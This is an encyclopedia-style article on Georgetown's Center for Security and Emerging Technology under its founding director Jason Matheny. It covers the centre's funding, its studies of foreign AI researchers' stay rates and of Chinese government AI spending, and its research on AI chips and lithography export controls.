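# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology under Jason Matheny, 2019 to 2021

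## The founding grant and the centre it paid for

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. It studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and provides research and advice to the US government and Congress. CSET opened in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, left in early 2021 for a post in the White House.

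Matheny came to Georgetown from the intelligence community, where he had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018. Before that, according to FCW's *IARPA gets a new director* (2015), he headed IARPA's Office for Anticipating Surprise, which develops ways of forecasting national security threats. He had also worked in global health for many years and co-founded New Harvest, an organisation that supports new agricultural biotechnologies. According to the speaker's note to his 2016 talk *Government-driven science and technology*, he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on existential risk, the risk of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He gave the talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most cost-effective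 ways of doing good. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he co-led the national AI research plan that the White House released in 2016. When CSET opened, he was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018.

In *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Georgetown University's interview about the new centre, Matheny said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply over the previous four years. He was speaking partly from his experience at IARPA, where he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare to counter, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. Sometimes he lacked time or could not reach the right expert, and technologists and analysts often worked too far apart. CSET was meant to provide the data and analysis he had lacked, and would work only on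 AI for its first two years.

Most of the evidence for this gap comes from the people who proposed to fill it, though some of it is concrete. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, gave an example in Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded. A congressional commission on China had sent her questions before a hearing, and they matched the centre's work so closely that she took her answers from colleagues' draft reports. The founders had also considered starting with biotechnology, but thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University already covered it well. Toner acknowledged that interest in AI might fade within two years, as she thought interest in blockchain had, in which case CSET would move to another subject. Years later,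 in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she recalled that people who heard about the plan for a whole organisation on the subject had asked whether it would have about four people.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy announced its support on 28 February 2019, the day of the public launch, in Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page that CSET's staff reviewed before publication, explains the reasons for the grant. The funder expected AI research to keep advancing quickly and to lead to more calls for government action. It thought that such action, whether large funding decisions or regulation, could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019, and that badly advised officials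 could make the technology more dangerous. It concluded that good long-term advice was among the most promising ways to reduce the risks, and that backing Matheny's team was the best opportunity it would see for some time to provide that advice.

The money paid for a capacity to advise governments and was not tied to any particular policy. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an essay from the winter of 2020–21, Muehlhauser explained why the funder was wary of backing particular policies. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, but it might also raise it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. The funder therefore did not know whether reaching a given goal would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". He listed the grants to CSET under better-informed training and advice for governments.

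The same essay shows that Open Philanthropy was looking further ahead than CSET. Open Philanthropy cared most about "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When Wiblin asked Toner whether people at CSET thought about machines capable of general reasoning, she said it was interesting weekend reading but not part of her day job. CSET wanted to inform decisions that officials would face soon. Muehlhauser saw no conflict in this, because he was willing to fund work on near-term questions if it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome, whatever the grantee thought about transformative AI.

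Open Philanthropy also thought that security and foreign policy officials in Washington often focus too much on technological superiority and confuse it with safety. It took this view from *Technology Roulette* (2018), which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had already funded efforts to bring the report to a wider audience.

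Danzig accepted that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than its adversaries. The usual justification is deterrence, since a stronger country is less likely to be attacked. But deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to do harm, so it does not prevent accidents. Danzig inferred from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems that complex, opaque and novel technologies which interact with one another will produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects. An emergent effect is a property of a whole system that is not found in any single part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of the way countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy added to these risks arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons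 if it waits.

Success in the race can therefore add to the danger, because other countries soon copy a new military technology and some of them will spend less on safety than the United States does. Danzig thought the common remedy of keeping a human "in the loop" had a small and shrinking benefit. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems from the start to fail less harmfully and recover quickly. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. His argument rests on analogy with older technologies, and he conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described. It gave the funder a reason for concern, but no measure of how much a think tank might reduce the risks.

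CSET's first research programme only partly addressed this concern. Matheny divided the work into three streams. One compared countries' AI capabilities by their investment, publications, data and hardware. Another dealt with the movement of skilled people and knowledge, including how to protect information from theft. Danzig's subject came up in the third, which dealt with how AI would affect other strategic technologies and how competing nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation. Toner said this was because CSET chose many of its topics by listening to policymakers, who in 2019 were asking mostly about competition between the United States and China.

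### The risks the funder named

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant along with its reasons for making it. It thought the grant might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, and useful advice might not be available yet. It also worried that if the centre succeeded in drawing attention to AI as a security matter, it could bring on heavy government involvement, especially regulation, before anyone knew how to regulate well. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to share its caution and to communicate carefully.

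The other risk the funder named was that Matheny might leave. His leadership was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and the funder wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It believed that he combined experience of government, attention to the dangers of new technology and an interest in doing good cost-effectively to a degree it had found in nobody else. It judged his standing in Washington from conversations with defence, intelligence and policy leaders, who spoke on background, so outsiders cannot check what they said. He left in February 2021, a little over two years into the five-year grant.

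Open Philanthropy went ahead with the grant because it practises "hits-based" giving, in which a few large successes are meant to make up for many failures. In July 2019, Wiblin described the grant as the organisation's largest to date.

### The founding team

Toner, an Australian, had worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, advising both officials and funders on policy for AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI before joining CSET. She knew the field and the funder, but she had never worked in the US government, and she said that nine months in Beijing had not made her an expert on China.

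William Hannas supplied that expertise. He had taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown before becoming the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the Central Intelligence Agency's Open Source Enterprise, which works from publicly available material. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had managed research programmes at IARPA, served as chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security, and led data work on scientific research at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown faculty member, studied how states use cyber operations against one another and had published a book on the subject in 2017. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had done survey research for large companies and consulted for federal agencies. Matheny also brought in a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, a former director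 of cyber policy at the Pentagon, and former employees of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

### How the centre worked

CSET divided its researchers into a team of analysts, who chose the questions and wrote the reports, and a team of data scientists, who found and prepared the material to answer those questions. Toner said this was based on the hypothesis that a great deal of information about AI is publicly available in research papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés, and that intelligence agencies may have neglected it because it is public.

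To turn such material into evidence, CSET bought commercial datasets and merged them with others. Its report on its first three years describes a collection of scholarly articles drawn from six sources in several languages. The data team removed duplicates, matched the different names used for the same organisation, and ran a program to pick out the papers on AI. An analyst could then compare what different countries publish without counting the same paper twice. The method misses secret work, which leaves no publications. Murdick told Schneider, in *CSET*, a profile in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that people raised this objection when he began such work in 2004. They told him to look for the places where data was missing, and he replied that there was no data there to look at.

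Much of the material on China was in Chinese, which CSET called "soft encryption". The centre therefore ran its own translation service, which took requests from staff and outsiders and published the translations when copyright allowed. Where no data existed, CSET ran surveys. In 2019 it asked foreign diplomats in the United States about their countries' priorities for cooperation on AI, and people with US doctorates in AI about their careers. In 2020 it surveyed Chinese researchers, and then asked AI professionals in industry about working with the Department of Defense. Staff designed each survey, and a university ethics board approved it.

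The grant also gave researchers time. Most think tanks must please a succession of funders with short deadlines, whereas CSET's researchers usually spent several months on a project the centre had chosen itself. They aimed to finish with a long report and a shorter piece, such as a newspaper article, which gave them a reason to approach officials. They also answered some quick questions from particular agencies. Toner thought that overworked officials would get more from someone who had read the visa rules closely and could name three specific changes than from brilliant new ideas. Schneider, who gave the centre an award, praised its reports for stating how confident the writers were in their different claims and recommendations, which he found rare in policy writing.

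Two CSET projects, CyberAI and Foretell, had separate identities. CyberAI, which Buchanan led, began in January 2020 with $2 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. According to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*, it would study how automation would change attack and defence in computer networks and whether automation would make accidents and escalation more likely. Foretell, a public forecasting site, followed in June 2020. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) explained that experts broke a broad scenario, such as a new cold war with China, into trends, and the trends into measurable questions, such as the volume of US-China trade by the end of the year. Registered volunteers then forecast the answers.

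### Growth and budget

In December 2018 CSET had two employees. When it launched publicly in February 2019, Georgetown University was already calling it the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy, a description that reflected the size of its grant more than the size of its staff. By July it had about 30 people. Its first papers came out in September 2019, at the same time as an intelligence conference that CSET co-hosted at Georgetown. CSET's *U.S. Will Suffer Without Wiser AI Investment* (2019) lists Danzig among the speakers, along with the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and an official who had been second in command of US intelligence until that summer.

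CSET gave its 200th briefing to policymakers in May 2020 and published its 50th piece of analysis that September, roughly one a week over its first year of publishing. These are the centre's own counts of its activity, but they don't measure its influence. Its three-year report gives larger totals, 53 full-time staff and 165 reports, but covers most of a year after Matheny left.

The founding grant came to $11 million a year over five years. Schneider compared CSET's budget of somewhat over $10 million with the $85 million that the Brookings Institution took in during 2020 and the $40 million of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSET was much smaller, but it spent nearly all its money on one technology, while Brookings and CSIS cover most of public or foreign policy. Schneider, who wrote reports on budgets for a living, estimated that a typical think-tank report costs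 between $100,000 and $200,000 and that some of CSET's must have cost more than $750,000. The vast majority of CSET's money came from one donor, while the older institutions had many.

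## Studies of AI researchers and of Chinese government spending

In December 2019, three months after its first papers, CSET published two reports that tested common beliefs in Washington about China and AI. CSET's researchers found very little evidence that foreign researchers trained at American universities were increasingly going home, many of them to China. They also thought it highly unlikely that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

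### How many foreign researchers stayed

The first belief had prominent supporters. Yolanda Gil, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said that more foreign PhD graduates were leaving the United States than before. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, wrote that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) left the country after their degrees. Remco Zwetsloot, who led CSET's work on the subject, responded to such claims in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. People who feared a brain drain usually relied on figures from China's Ministry of Education. The ministry reported that eight students came home in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one for every ten in the early 2000s. But it counted Chinese students in all countries, did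 not separate them by degree or subject, and did not explain publicly how it had gathered the numbers.

For CSET's *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities. They also analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and several surveys. About 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The five-year stay rate was above 90 percent for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners, such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than 20 percent went to China. These figures imply that fewer than about 4 percent of foreign graduates had moved to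 China within five years.

The researchers found no recent decline either. About 90 percent of the foreigners who graduated in 2018 stayed to work, roughly the same as in 2014. In April 2020 Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham examined the plans that new PhDs in many fields reported in an annual government census, and again found little evidence that the United States was losing its appeal.

Zwetsloot acknowledged two large gaps in the data. The career histories stopped five years after graduation, so recent graduates might have taken a first job in the United States while planning to leave later. Good data existed only for PhDs, who made up 5 percent of the foreigners graduating in AI-related subjects. Master's graduates made up 79 percent, and no government survey tracked their employment.

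*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had earned AI doctorates at leading US universities in the previous ten years, to learn why they stayed or left. The earlier report had named immigration difficulties and cultural factors as the main reasons graduates left. But of the 43 respondents who worked abroad, only 33 percent said the US immigration system had been extremely relevant to their decision, compared with 60 percent for job opportunities elsewhere and 57 percent for family obligations. These percentages are rough, since 33 percent of this group is only about 14 people.

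Immigration problems were more common among those who had stayed in the United States. Of the non-citizens working there, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and over three-quarters of these said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Of the non-citizens working in other countries, of whom there were only 24, 12 percent reported such difficulties with their host country. This suggests that immigration rules could lead more people to leave in the future but were not the main cause of past departures.

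### The proposed reforms and what became of them

The talent report therefore based its case for reform on what might happen in the future. Stay rates were high, but the authors thought the United States could no longer count on being the only place to do advanced work. The American share of the world's funding deals for AI start-ups had fallen from more than 70 percent in 2013 to 40 percent in 2018, and nearly two dozen countries had recently introduced visas for entrepreneurs. The report warned, in a passage that Axios quoted in *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), that even a brief rise in other countries' appeal could have lasting effects.

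The wait for a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, was getting longer. US law gives the citizens of any one country at most 7 percent of the year's green cards, and by one estimate an Indian with an AI doctorate would wait around 50 years. Many graduates depended on Optional Practical Training, a programme that lets foreign STEM graduates work for up to three years on a student visa. Opponents were challenging the programme in court. Start-ups often could not afford to sponsor a visa. Among graduates who went into the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans worked at small companies, compared with fewer than 20 percent of foreigners.

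The authors proposed writing Optional Practical Training into law, creating a visa for entrepreneurs, and removing the numerical caps on green cards for graduates in demand. In February 2022, the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a version of the last proposal, an exemption from the country caps for people with STEM doctorates (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*). The bill led to the CHIPS and Science Act that August, but the final law did not include the exemption.

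In its report on its first three years, CSET claimed "significant uptake" of its immigration work by both the Trump and Biden administrations. Its example was a June 2021 White House report that cited different CSET research, on workers in the semiconductor industry. The citation shows that officials read CSET's work on foreign talent, but not that they adopted the 2019 reforms.

### The worry about technology transfer

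A high stay rate did not rule out a security risk, because knowledge can move to China while the person who has it stays in the United States. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, one of CSET's first papers, Hannas and Chang (2019) used Chinese-language sources to survey how China obtains technical knowledge from other countries. Some methods are legal, such as buying foreign companies, joint research and sending students to US universities. Others, such as espionage and breach of contract, are illegal. Hannas and Chang called a third group "extralegal" because outsiders rarely examine these transfers and so cannot know whether they break the law.

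The extralegal methods include hundreds of state programmes that recruit scientists abroad. Under an arrangement known as "two bases", a recruit keeps living abroad and sends information to China. In CSET's career data, such a recruit would count as having stayed.

Hannas and Chang judged that the main channels for transferring AI knowledge to China were not illegal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, went unmonitored outside China. They thought China was unlikely to give up these methods, because they worked. They also rejected the idea that a country that copies cannot innovate. Their evidence that the channels exist is good, since much of it comes from Chinese ministries' own plans and announcements. But they offered representative examples and did not measure how much knowledge passed through each channel, and they left open how far the state coordinated the channels.

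The talent researchers recommended that the United States address these concerns with narrow measures: creating an interagency task force, collecting more public information about foreign recruitment, and passing a disclosure law for recruiters modelled on the one for foreign lobbyists. They thought broad restrictions would probably backfire. AI knowledge is so widespread that the United States could hardly contain it without its allies. In a separate paper on China's approach to technical talent, Zwetsloot wrote that Chinese officials saw America's ability to attract and keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their plans, so driving those researchers away would help China.

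The two teams disagreed little about this. Zwetsloot and Arnold had contributed to the paper on technology transfer, and Hannas and Chang's recommendations included more immigration of people with AI skills. Neither team had data that could show whether most of the harm came from a few identifiable programmes and institutions, in which case narrow measures could work, or from thousands of ordinary contacts.

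The Trump administration chose wider restrictions. A later study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, described security measures against Chinese technology transfer, general visa rules that affected Chinese applicants most, and travel bans during the coronavirus pandemic. It accepted that some of these had a legitimate basis but concluded that together they made it harder for Chinese scientists and engineers to live and work in the United States.

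### Later evidence on stay rates

Later research has filled both of the gaps that Zwetsloot described. Corrigan and colleagues used a government survey of doctorate holders to look beyond the first five years. Of about 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015, 77 percent were still living there in February 2017, including 90 percent of the Chinese and 87 percent of the Indians. O'Brien (2024), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, found that only half of foreign master's graduates stay in the long term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs. His figures cover all subjects, but if AI is similar, the high stay rates of 2019 apply to only a small minority of the foreigners whom American universities train in AI.

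Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, used a different method, linking dissertations to later publications and inferring where each scientist lived from their employer. About 10 percent of the STEM graduates had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within fifteen; in AI the fifteen-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent. These percentages include American graduates, who seldom leave, so the rate among foreign graduates must be higher. If nearly all of those who left were foreign, roughly a quarter of the foreign graduates had left within five years and half within fifteen.

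The five-year result is close to CSET's, but the fifteen-year result is well below what Corrigan and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Shvadron and colleagues counted only people who kept publishing, while people who have moved abroad are hard to reach with the government survey. Shvadron and colleagues also found that the United States still benefits from scientists' new work after they leave. US patent owners account for about half of the patent citations to that work, compared with about 10 percent for the country the scientists moved to.

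The evidence on leading Chinese AI researchers favours CSET more clearly. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, despite the tension of those years, 87 were still at US institutions and 10 had gone to China. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A stay rate counts every departure equally, so it doesn't measure how much China gained from his.

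A stay rate also leaves out people who never come. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published a new count of leading AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, mainly because more Chinese researchers chose to stay and work at home. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, described a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution that similarly found that China now produces frontier AI researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad.

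CSET had seen an early sign of this in its talent report, which noted that the number of US universities reporting that foreign students had turned down places in order to study at home or in a third country tripled between 2016 and 2018. But the report's main measure could not capture the change, because the United States can keep nearly everyone who arrives and still lose its lead. Policy has since moved further from the report's advice. The Straits Times, in *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that the Trump administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China had introduced a visa for scientists and was offering large research grants. The argument over restrictions has hardly changed. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) again called for tight controls in sensitive areas and opposed sweeping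 ones.

### How much China's government spent on AI

The best-known figure for Chinese AI spending came from a July 2018 speech by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. She estimated that China's total spending on AI systems had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method. She also did not say that this was government money or that it went to research, but commentators assumed both. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, pointed to an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development (R&D) in 2020.

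China publishes no total for public spending on AI research, so Acharya and Arnold made an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of about ten. They multiplied the Ministry of Finance's 2018 spending figure for each kind of research by the share they estimated concerned AI.

| Kind of research | Total spending (billion RMB) | Share for AI | Spending on AI | Authors' certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
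| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Defence R&D | Up to about 185 | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| All AI R&D | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

AI's share of basic research funding was estimated using data from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. A search of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" found 1,268 grants, which accounted for 3.1 percent of the grant money. In the foundation's own accounts for its main programme, AI received 1.2 percent of the funding, or 3.2 percent if automation is included.

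To estimate spending on applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold examined 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programmes, which described 594 projects. Twenty-two projects met a strict test, which required the description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a known AI method. Eighty-five met a broader test that also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot". The calls gave no budgets for individual projects, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its projects. AI's share was 3 percent under the strict test and 13 percent under the broader one. They cut the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the additional projects were mostly about building hardware. Adding basic research gives a civilian total of about $1.7 to $5.7 billion.

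The defence figure is closer to a guess. The ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion RMB with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this was military, though they considered that highly unlikely. They also assumed that about 60 percent of it paid for R&D, as an earlier study had found for 2011, and that the armed forces devoted about the same share to AI as civilian agencies did. This gave at most about $2.7 billion.

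The civilian estimate depends most on its weakest step, calculating the AI share of applied research and development. This category makes up more than nine-tenths of the civilian total, but its AI share comes from calls worth 13.6 billion RMB, less than 4 percent of the spending they represent. Most of those calls dated from 2019, not 2018. Acharya and Arnold called the assumption behind this step "admittedly crude" and asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own, since they had calculated them only to find the order of magnitude.

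They had low to moderate confidence that China had spent a few billion dollars on AI, and moderate to high confidence that it had not spent tens of billions. The second conclusion is stronger because it depends little on the details of the estimate. The ministry reported $63.3 billion for all R&D in 2018, less than the $70 billion that commentators attributed to AI alone. Even $20 billion for AI would have taken almost a third of that total, at a time when China was also investing heavily in many other technologies.

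Some of the larger claims counted "guidance funds", through which Chinese governments invest in companies alongside private investors. Acharya and Arnold left these out because buying shares in a company is not research spending. They also found that the announced sums were often far larger than the money raised. Shanghai's AI fund, for example, had a target of $15 billion and opened with a tenth of that. They estimated that, on generous assumptions, such funds might have put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018.

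### An outside check

In February 2020 a research centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, published its own study of Chinese civilian spending. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) identified only $138 million in 2018 that they could reasonably compare with US spending on AI research. They presented this as a lower bound based on three funding programmes, two of which CSET had also used. Colvin had commented on a draft of CSET's paper, so the study was not wholly independent.

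Colvin and colleagues put AI's share of the Natural Science Foundation's grants at 1.0 percent, near the bottom of CSET's range. For the National Key R&D Programmes they found 0.7 percent, far below CSET's 3 to 13 percent, although they examined about 50 percent more spending. The difference came mainly from their use of the US government's definition of AI, which excludes projects that belong mainly to another field such as robotics. In CSET's calculation, a share of 0.7 percent would reduce the minimum estimate for applied research and development from $1.6 billion to about $400 million.

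Colvin and colleagues would not have accepted that calculation, because they thought a credible national total was impossible. The two programmes with complete data account for only about 10 percent of China's civilian R&D spending, and both research teams had chosen programmes already known to fund AI, which could make any extrapolation too high. Their criticism weakens CSET's claim that China spent a few billion dollars, but doesn't support the claim that it spent tens of billions.

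The estimate mattered in Washington because officials were using China's supposed spending to argue for more US spending. The South China Morning Post, in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, observed that a lower figure would undercut some of the assumptions behind that argument. CSET's estimate was of the same order as planned US spending for 2020, which was nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and about $4 billion for the Pentagon. A month earlier, the NSCAI, of which Matheny was a member, had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

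## Research on AI chips and export controls

CSET's studies of talent and spending tested beliefs already common in Washington, but few people there had studied computer chips when CSET took up the subject. Saif Khan, a former patent attorney who joined the centre in 2019, started from China's published plans for its own technology and looked for points where other countries could slow it down. Murdick told Schneider that this search led Khan to chipmaking machines, because democratic countries had all of the most advanced capability. CSET gave him several years to pursue the idea.

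In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) argued that leading AI work depends on specialised chips, and that making them requires lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the machines China needed. If those two countries and the United States restricted sales together, China would have to keep importing its best chips. Longer papers over the next thirteen months supplied the evidence and developed the idea into a policy.

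### Why AI needs specialised chips

CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in April 2020, concluded that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls, leaving hardware as the remaining option.

From the 1960s until the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out calculations, and smaller ones run faster and use less energy. General-purpose processors (CPUs) improved so quickly and sold in such large numbers that specialised chips had trouble competing. But as transistors shrank to a few atoms across, further progress became slow and expensive, and designing chips for particular tasks became more worthwhile.

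AI requires huge numbers of identical calculations that do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can do many at once, while a CPU does them largely in sequence. AI chips also use less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors per calculation, and some save time by storing an entire AI algorithm on the chip. Developers mostly train AI on graphics processors (GPUs), which chip companies originally designed for images.

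Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs. A thousandfold gain equals 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) estimated that, over a typical three-year life, a chip made with the latest technology was at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with old technology. Specialising the design for AI made a chip another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. Training a leading system could already cost up to $100 million, so few developers could afford to do without the best chips.

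The largest of these figures compare an AI chip with a CPU, but China did not face that choice. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reported that the Chinese company Huawei had already designed an AI chip that could compete with the leading ones, although the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it. Controls on machines would deprive China of modern manufacturing, so the relevant figure is the smaller one, around tenfold. *Compute Governance*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questioned whether research on advanced AI needs leading-edge specialised hardware at all, and called this assumption the central simplification in existing proposals.

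### How companies make a chip

Making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more international border crossings. Engineers first design the chip by deciding what it should do, drawing up its circuits, converting them into a physical layout and checking that it will work. Modern chips have billions of components, so designers rely on specialised software.

A factory, or "fab", then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the coating. An etching machine carves the exposed pattern into the film below. The fab cleans and flattens the surface and repeats these steps, sometimes for dozens of layers. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into separate chips, connects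 each one to wires, encloses it in a protective case and tests it.

Intel does all of this itself. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, pays other companies to do the manufacturing. TSMC had 54 percent of the contract market for logic chips, the kind that perform calculations. Khan and colleagues estimated how much each stage contributed to the industry's total value in 2019, and which countries' companies did the work:

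| Stage or input | Share of value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Packaging and testing | 9.6% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| Machines for fabs | 14.9% | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
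| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Whole supply chain | | 39% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

The shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, so a Taiwanese company's factory in China counts as Taiwanese. China did best in packaging, which needs the most labour and the least expertise. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had reached the "14 nanometre" generation, three generations behind the "5 nanometre" state of the art. Each generation, or node, packs in about twice as many transistors as the one before. But SMIC could process only 6,000 14-nanometre wafers a month, 0.2 percent of world capacity at 16 nanometres and below.

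### Why Khan chose lithography

American companies controlled design software even more completely than the Dutch and Japanese controlled lithography, but software is easy to pirate. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) thought the best chokepoints were expensive physical goods that are hard to copy, come from few suppliers and require skills people learn only by doing the work.

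Lithography machines fit this description best. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML made them. Each had about 100,000 parts and cost more than $100 million, and factories needed them to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. Argon fluoride immersion machines, the next best kind, use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to 7 nanometres. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold them. The main Chinese manufacturer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had a machine for 90-nanometre chips, but even Chinese factories did not use it for mass production.

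Lithography also limits the rest of a factory, because a fab that cannot print fine circuits has no use for the other machines on its production line. Each type of lithography machine serves a known range of nodes, so regulators can choose fairly precisely which chips to restrict.

In 2019 Khan forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. He also forecast that if China lost access to advanced foreign equipment, its factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometre chips. He described his assessment of China's prospects as preliminary.

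### What the papers recommended

By January 2021 Khan was recommending that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse licences by default for sales of EUV and immersion machines to Chinese fabs. US officials were then deciding case by case and usually approved the sales. Khan also recommended that the three governments and other producers restrict the patterned plates and light-sensitive chemicals, and that the US government stop software companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. If the Dutch refused to join, the United States and Japan could restrict other machines, such as advanced etching and inspection tools. Khan treated controls on Chinese chip designers as a fallback.

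He considered several cut-offs for restricting equipment. Restricting it for 45 nanometres and below would leave China making chips that cost 25 times as much as the best ones, but China already had many factories at that level. With a cut-off at 28 nanometres they would cost 13 times as much, and with one at 16 nanometres, five times as much. He thought either of these two cut-offs would stay effective for longer.

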